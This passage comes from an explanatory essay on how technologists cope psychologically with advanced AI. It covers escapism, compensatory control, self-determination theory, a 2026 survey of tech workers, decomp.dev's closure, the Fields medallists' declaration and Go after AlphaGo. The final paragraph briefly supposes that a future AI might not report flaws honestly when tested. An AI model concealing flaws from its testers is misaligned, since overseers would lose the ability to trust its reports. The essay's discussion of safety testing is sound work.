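In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religious studies scholar Robert Geraci compared popular books by Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and others with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. He found the same basic story in both, in which people feel out of place in a world divided between good and bad. A perfect new world will soon replace it, and the saved will live there in new bodies.

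In the religious version, God defeats evil and raises the dead. In the technological version, machine intelligence overcomes the limits of biology, and people avoid death by copying their minds into computers. Evolution replaces God as the guarantee that this will happen. The Gray Area, a Vox podcast, extended the comparison to successionism in a conversation with the writer Sigal Samuel.

The comparison fits technologists who hope that AI will make them immortal. It fits successionists less well if they expect humanity to disappear and don't expect to survive as copied minds, because then they wouldn't be saved. Geraci also studied books written for the public, which are a poor guide to what engineers believe. A resemblance to religion doesn't make a forecast false, and it doesn't show whether the forecast makes people passive. Some believers work for salvation instead of waiting for it,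 as Moravec and Kurzweil did by building machines.

### Trusting someone more powerful

Compensatory control theory, which the social psychologist Aaron Kay and colleagues proposed in 2008, would explain why powerless people might take comfort in a benevolent AI. According to the theory, people want to believe the world is orderly, and feeling in control of their own lives helps them believe it. If they lose that feeling, they place more trust in a powerful outside agent, such as God or a government, that seems able to keep order.

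In one of Kay's experiments, some participants recalled a good event they had controlled, and others recalled a good event they hadn't. The second group then expressed stronger belief in a God who controls what happens. Because both groups recalled good events, a bad mood is less likely to explain the difference.

In 2018 Suzanne Hoogeveen, Kay and two colleagues tried to replicate that result with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States, following a plan they had published in advance. Recalling a lack of control didn't increase belief in a controlling God in either country, and the data favoured no effect. Americans who generally felt less in control of their lives believed more strongly in such a God, but Dutch participants did not. The American finding fits the theory, though religious upbringing or poverty could also explain it.

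The failed replication doesn't rule the theory out, because remembering powerlessness for a few minutes is very different from living with it for years. But it does remove one of the main reasons to believe the theory. A 2010 study by Bastiaan Rutjens and colleagues is more relevant to AI because it found that people whose sense of control was threatened believed more strongly in human progress. But it also relied on brief experiments, and its participants weren't choosing between working on a danger and trusting someone else to deal with it.

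Coxon used to assume that governments would slow AI down if necessary. This could have been compensatory control, but it could equally have been an ordinary forecast, since governments do restrict other dangerous technologies. He dropped the assumption as the evidence changed, which is easier to do with a forecast than with a belief needed for comfort.

### Which cases are escapism?

The same action can be escapism for one person and not for another, depending on what it does for the person and whether it has a realistic chance of affecting the danger.

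| Case | Escapism? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon's and Benton's departures | No | Both continued trying to reduce the danger |
| Sharma's departure | Not shown | He stepped back, but gave reasons other than relief and planned to write about the crises |
| Not saving for retirement | Usually not | It follows from a forecast, whether or not the forecast is right |
| Leaving university for safety work | No | The student is trying to reduce the danger |
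| Easy research with a plausible use | No | It may reduce the danger, even if it is also comforting |
| Easy research that the researcher privately thinks is useless | Yes, if it eases distress | It replaces an attempt to solve the problem |
| Successionism reached by argument | No | It is a judgement about what would be good |
| Successionism adopted to stop feeling afraid | Yes | It changes the feeling and leaves the danger alone |
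| Trust that a benevolent AI or a government will cope | Only if comfort is the reason for it | The same trust could be a reasonable forecast |

The clearest cases of escapism depend on private motives, so they are the hardest for outsiders to identify. No study has established how many alignment researchers or successionists have those motives. The public cases are easier to judge, and most of them are protests, career changes or responses consistent with an extreme forecast.

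Escapism isn't always a fault either. If Ilse plays a video game for an hour because she can't stop thinking about extinction, the game relieves her distress but does nothing about AI. If it helps her sleep well and find a flaw in a model the next morning, the hour was still useful. Escapism becomes a problem when she has found the flaw and plays every evening instead of reporting it.

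## What happens when AI takes over technologists' own work?

Some technologists lose pride or interest in their work when AI does it better than they can, while others find a new reason to continue. Technologists can feel this loss of skill and standing without expecting AI to kill anyone. Many have already experienced it, so their reactions are easier to study than reactions to a forecast of extinction.

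Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on the technology podcast Hard Fork that being good at writing code was "like a part of my identity". He found it a bit threatening to realise that AI systems were going to be much better at it, even though he builds those systems and benefits from them more than almost anyone. *AI anxiety is so widespread* (Barry, 2026) quotes him alongside Chris Brockett, a Microsoft researcher who went to hospital thinking he was having a heart attack after he came across a program that could do essentially everything he had spent decades mastering. The article's headline is about Microsoft researchers having panic attacks, but Brockett is the only example, and his story comes from a book that is several years old.

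### Competence, autonomy and connection

*Self-determination theory*, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed from the 1970s on, is one explanation for why such a loss can reduce motivation. They proposed that people work most willingly when an activity meets three needs. *Competence* is the feeling of being effective and getting better at something. *Autonomy* is the feeling of acting by choice, which people can have even when following someone else's plan, if they agree with it. *Relatedness* is connection with other people.

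The theory grew out of a surprising result in a 1971 experiment. Deci asked 24 students to solve block puzzles in three sessions, and in the second he paid half of them a dollar for each solution. In every session he left the room for eight minutes and recorded what they did. In the third session, when nobody was paid, the students who had earned money spent less of those eight minutes on the puzzles than they had in the first. Deci thought they had begun to see the puzzles as something they did for money. His sample was small, but in 1999 he and two colleagues pooled 128 experiments and found that rewards people expected tended to reduce their interest, while praise for doing well tended to increase it. Other psychologists dispute how often rewards reduce interest outside the laboratory.

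Marek, the imaginary engineer, could lose all three. Suppose he used to spend two days tracking down a fault, and an AI agent now finds it in ten minutes. He feels less competent, because the agent's speed makes his own skill look unimpressive. He loses autonomy if his manager tells him to use the agent for everything. And he loses some contact with his colleagues, because he now takes his questions to the agent instead of to the engineer at the next desk.

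The same agent could also meet those needs. If Marek has always wanted to design a tool for biologists but couldn't write the interface, he can now choose to build it in a weekend and show it to people who are glad to have it. The theory therefore predicts that the effect of better AI on programmers' morale will depend on what the AI replaces and who decides how to use it.

### A survey of technology workers

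Noam Segal, a research leader at the design software company Figma, and Lenny Rachitsky, who writes a newsletter about building products, ran the largest recent survey on the subject. *How tech workers are feeling in 2026* (Segal and Rachitsky, 2026) asked how working with AI had changed the way people saw themselves professionally.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Amplified: can do more, and better | 49.0% |
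| Redefined: the role is changing, neither clearly for better nor for worse | 27.4% |
| Destabilized: less sure where they stand | 13.9% |
| Diminished: less essential or valuable | 5.0% |
| Unchanged | 3.2% |

About half of the respondents feel better about themselves, about a fifth feel worse, and most of the rest aren't sure. This is a fairer summary than Segal and Rachitsky's description of a workforce splitting in two, with one half amplified and the other shaken. Only 18.9% of respondents chose one of the two negative answers, and more than a quarter chose the neutral one.

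The people who felt diminished were much less optimistic about their careers than those who felt amplified. The gap was about 1.55 standard deviations, which would put the average amplified person ahead of roughly 94% of the diminished group. Segal and Rachitsky point out that this is almost three times the gap between founders and everyone else. That comparison makes the AI gap look larger, because it compares the most optimistic group with the least optimistic and leaves out everyone in between. The two questions also overlap, since someone who feels less valuable because of AI is nearly bound to be less hopeful about their career. A person in a bad mood might also answer both questions negatively.

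Respondents' comments fit self-determination theory fairly well. One wrote, "I'm amplified, but my brain is rotting, and my work feels worse." Another admitted to following Claude, Anthropic's model, without thinking hard or fully understanding the code they approved. A third missed brainstorming with humans. Segal and Rachitsky also grouped respondents by the emotions they reported. The most resentful group made up 12% of the sample, and everyone in it said they felt pressured to use AI. Founders, who have the most control over their work, were the happiest.

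Some people had benefited from AI taking over this work, while others had lost out. In a podcast conversation transcribed in StationLM's *How tech workers actually feel about AI in 2026* (2026), Segal said that people, such as a marketer who had always wanted to be an engineer, enjoyed using abilities their job titles had hidden.

Surveyed technologists worried more about their workload than about losing their jobs. 51% worried about having to do more for the same pay and 46% feared an unsustainable pace, while 22% worried about losing their job to AI. Half said that AI was replacing parts of their job to at least a moderate extent, but this had almost no correlation with worry about layoffs (0.05). The share reporting significant burnout rose from 44.7% to 55.7% in a year, but the quality of people's managers predicted burnout better than people's own feelings about AI did.

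The survey is weaker evidence about programmers than its size suggests. According to the methods note in *Lenny's Newsletter*, 5,920 people responded and the analysis covers the 5,332 who had jobs. Of these, 46.9% were product managers, who decide what a team should build, and only 12.6% were engineers. *The impact of AI on software engineers in 2026* (Gergely, 2026) surveyed more than 900 readers of a newsletter for engineers and found that AI tools were affecting different types of engineers unevenly.

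Segal and Rachitsky also dropped the previous year's questions about belonging and plans to quit, so their results can't show whether people who felt diminished were giving up. Many of those people may be unhappy and working harder than ever.

### The scoreboard at decomp.dev

Luke Street, a programmer known online as encounter, started the website decomp.dev in 2024 for hobbyists who reconstruct the code of old video games. A finished game contains only machine code, which is very hard for people to read. In *matching decompilation*, volunteers write readable code that compiles into exactly the same machine code as the original. This took years for many games, and the site showed each project's progress as a percentage.

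In October 2026, Street announced that the site was winding down. Tom's Hardware's *Game decompilation hub freezes leaderboard* recounts that AI models early that year still needed a lot of human cleanup and cost too much for what they produced. Later models, especially OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, were cheaper, faster and much better at the work.

Street wrote that AI could speed up decompilation significantly with guidance and careful review, but he blamed people who copied unfinished projects and "finished" them with AI, sometimes against the wishes of the volunteers who had started them. He wrote that these copies were "tearing apart our community fabric", according to VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing*. Others rushed out barely working versions of games for modern computers, using code they hadn't helped to reconstruct.

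In a statement quoted in GamesRadar's *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken*, Street wrote that the percentages had been a fun source of motivation "when every fraction of a percent took real human effort". They worked much like the praise in Deci's experiments, because volunteers could see a rising number as a sign of progress on something difficult. Once anyone could raise the number by paying for more AI, it was no longer a sign of skill. It didn't necessarily reflect understanding either, since unguided models could produce code that matched perfectly but looked nothing like what the original developers would have written.

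For Street, the point had been to understand the games. Engadget's *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* quotes him saying that volunteers loved these games and wanted to uncover the mysteries their developers had left behind. AI hasn't made that impossible, but a volunteer who spends months working out how a game decides where its monsters appear may finish to find that a stranger has already reverse engineered the whole game and released the result.

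The closure was also partial. Street removed the public index and leaderboard and stopped accepting new projects, but existing ones still report their progress, and he set no date for a full shutdown. He considered banning AI-assisted projects impractical, because low-effort work is hard to define and one hobbyist can't police hundreds of projects. He gave up on running a fair scoreboard, perhaps judging correctly what he could control, and hoped that removing it would reduce the harm it was doing.

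A second volunteer group, Jazzband, had reached a similar point in March. It let everyone who joined change its shared software. Willison (2026) quotes Jannis Leidel explaining that this had become unsafe amid a flood of AI-generated contributions, only one in ten of which met projects' standards. Leidel's complaint was about trust between members and had little to do with whether AI could outperform them.

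Meanwhile, people who could never have done such work were enjoying it. 404 Media's *‘Reverse-Engineer Anything’ Is the New Wild West of AI* describes people using AI to strip adverts from their televisions and revive exercise mirrors that the manufacturer had abandoned. The same AI abilities that had spoiled the veterans' hobby gave these people competence and control, though some may understand the software no better than before.

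### Mathematicians who defend understanding

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that thousands of AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Three days later 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a declaration, which Tao (2026) reproduces in full in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

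The medallists accepted that AI can solve major open problems. They objected to companies using such problems as a benchmark, because solving a problem "is only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A mathematician who solves one usually develops new methods, which others discuss and simplify until they can be taught to students. The medallists feared that a flood of hurried proofs would disrupt this process and leave earlier researchers without credit. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods* reports that Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the signers, compared the issue to the difference between climbing Everest and arriving at the summit by air.

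That article also asks whether mathematicians are defending their own interests. They certainly have interests to defend, but the idea that their purpose is to produce human understanding predates AI that can beat them. The mathematician William Thurston argued for it in 1994, when no computer could compete with them.

Timothy Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, agreed that mathematics faces a crisis but refused to sign. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) objected that many mathematicians, including himself, are driven mainly by the wish to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end. He didn't want to tell them that their temperament was wrong. The declaration offers them little comfort because it defends understanding, which was never their main goal.

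Gowers's own research group in Cambridge has lost one of its main motivations. The group was trying to get computers to prove interesting theorems by working out how people do it, and language models can now prove such theorems without the group's insights. Gowers still thinks understanding how people find proofs is interesting and valuable.

*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) presents two different challenges to the declaration. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, compares the prestige of hard proofs to that of finding longitude at sea, a problem that once occupied brilliant people and that a satellite receiver now solves. He argues that nobody mourns the old skill and that mathematicians should look for new horizons. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich, agrees that understanding matters most but points out that universities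 have spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they publish. He finds it strange to build such a system and then blame machines for doing well in it.

AI may also become better than people at explaining mathematics, and mathematicians who mainly want to produce new explanations could then lose that role too. They could still work to understand the subject themselves, which nobody can do for them, just as nobody can get fit for someone else. But universities pay mathematicians largely for what they contribute to others, so they may not pay for work that only improves a mathematician's own understanding.

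### Go after AlphaGo

Players of the board game Go have had a decade to adjust to AI that can beat them. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of his generation, four games to one. Lee retired in November 2019, aged 36. He said that even if he became the best player in the world, there would still be an opponent nobody could beat.

His retirement looks a lot like resignation, and he was right that he couldn't beat the best programs. But AI may not have been his only reason. He had talked about retiring as early as 2013, and he had fallen out with the Korean players' association.

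Most Go professionals kept playing, and they improved. Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021 in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023). They used a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after each player's move with the chance after the move the program would have chosen. If the player's move left a 52% chance and the program's left 55%, the player's decision was three percentage points worse. After superhuman programs appeared, players' decisions became significantly better. Players also made more moves that nobody had made before in the recorded games, and these new moves became more closely associated with good decisions.

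Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs may have encouraged players to break with tradition and explore. Players could also have memorised moves the programs often play, which would score well because a program did the scoring. Even moves that were new among humans may have come from a program. Either way, the players became stronger, so losing to AI did not lead the profession as a whole to stop trying.

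The study measured the quality of moves, not how players felt about them. Lee later said he could no longer enjoy the game, and an active player could feel the same while playing better than ever. Such a player would resemble the technology workers who told Segal and Rachitsky they were producing more but thinking less.

### Who stops and who finds a new purpose?

In these cases, people seem to have found it easier to continue when they had more than one reason for doing the work. Gowers lost one motive but kept another. Lee had wanted to be the best, and AI made that goal meaningless to him. Street still cared about understanding games, but his hobby also depended on people respecting one another's projects. These are only a few prominent people, though, and nobody has followed a large group of technologists to see whether those with several motives continue longer.

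Circumstances probably matter at least as much as character. Go professionals can still earn a living although a computer would beat them, because tournament organisers forbid players to consult programs during a game and fans want to watch people compete. But a company that buys software mostly cares whether it works. Marek could go on writing code by hand in the evenings, but his employer has little reason to pay him for it.

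People with established reputations can also change their purpose more easily. A Fields medallist can spend three years understanding one proof without risking a permanent job, while a postdoc who does the same may have no publications when the contract ends. In Segal and Rachitsky's survey, senior managers were less reluctant than individual staff to recommend their line of work to a newcomer. One late-career respondent expected to be safe but unable to hire and train younger people, and felt bad about saying so.

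For some people, AI's effect on motivation may depend on whether they are pressured to use it. Suppose one programmer chooses to give the dull parts of a job to AI and keep the interesting ones, while another's manager gives both to the AI and leaves the programmer to check the results. If self-determination theory is right, the first should stay more motivated, even if both use the same model for the same number of hours.

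### Losing a skill and fearing extinction

These cases are only a rough guide to people who fear extinction. Lee learned from playing AlphaGo that he couldn't beat it consistently, though he did win a game. Someone who has given up on preventing extinction has much weaker evidence that effort is useless. A mathematician can also find a new purpose after AI has solved a famous problem, which would be impossible after human extinction.

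Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" tried something similar in advance, by replacing the goal of survival with improving its odds. But this new goal still depends on the old one, since slightly better odds are valuable mainly because humanity might survive. The mathematicians' goal does not depend on their old one in this way, because understanding a theorem is worthwhile even if a machine proved it first.

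The two kinds of loss can also affect the same person. Suppose Ilse, the imaginary model tester, expects next year's AI to take a day to find the flaws that take her three months. She may conclude that her safety work is pointless, and a colleague may think she is despairing about extinction when she is mostly upset about becoming unnecessary. But her work might still be worthwhile even if she is right about next year's AI. If that AI is going to do the testing, someone has to find out this year whether it would report flaws honestly. A flaw she finds now could also matter more because so much later work will depend on that model.
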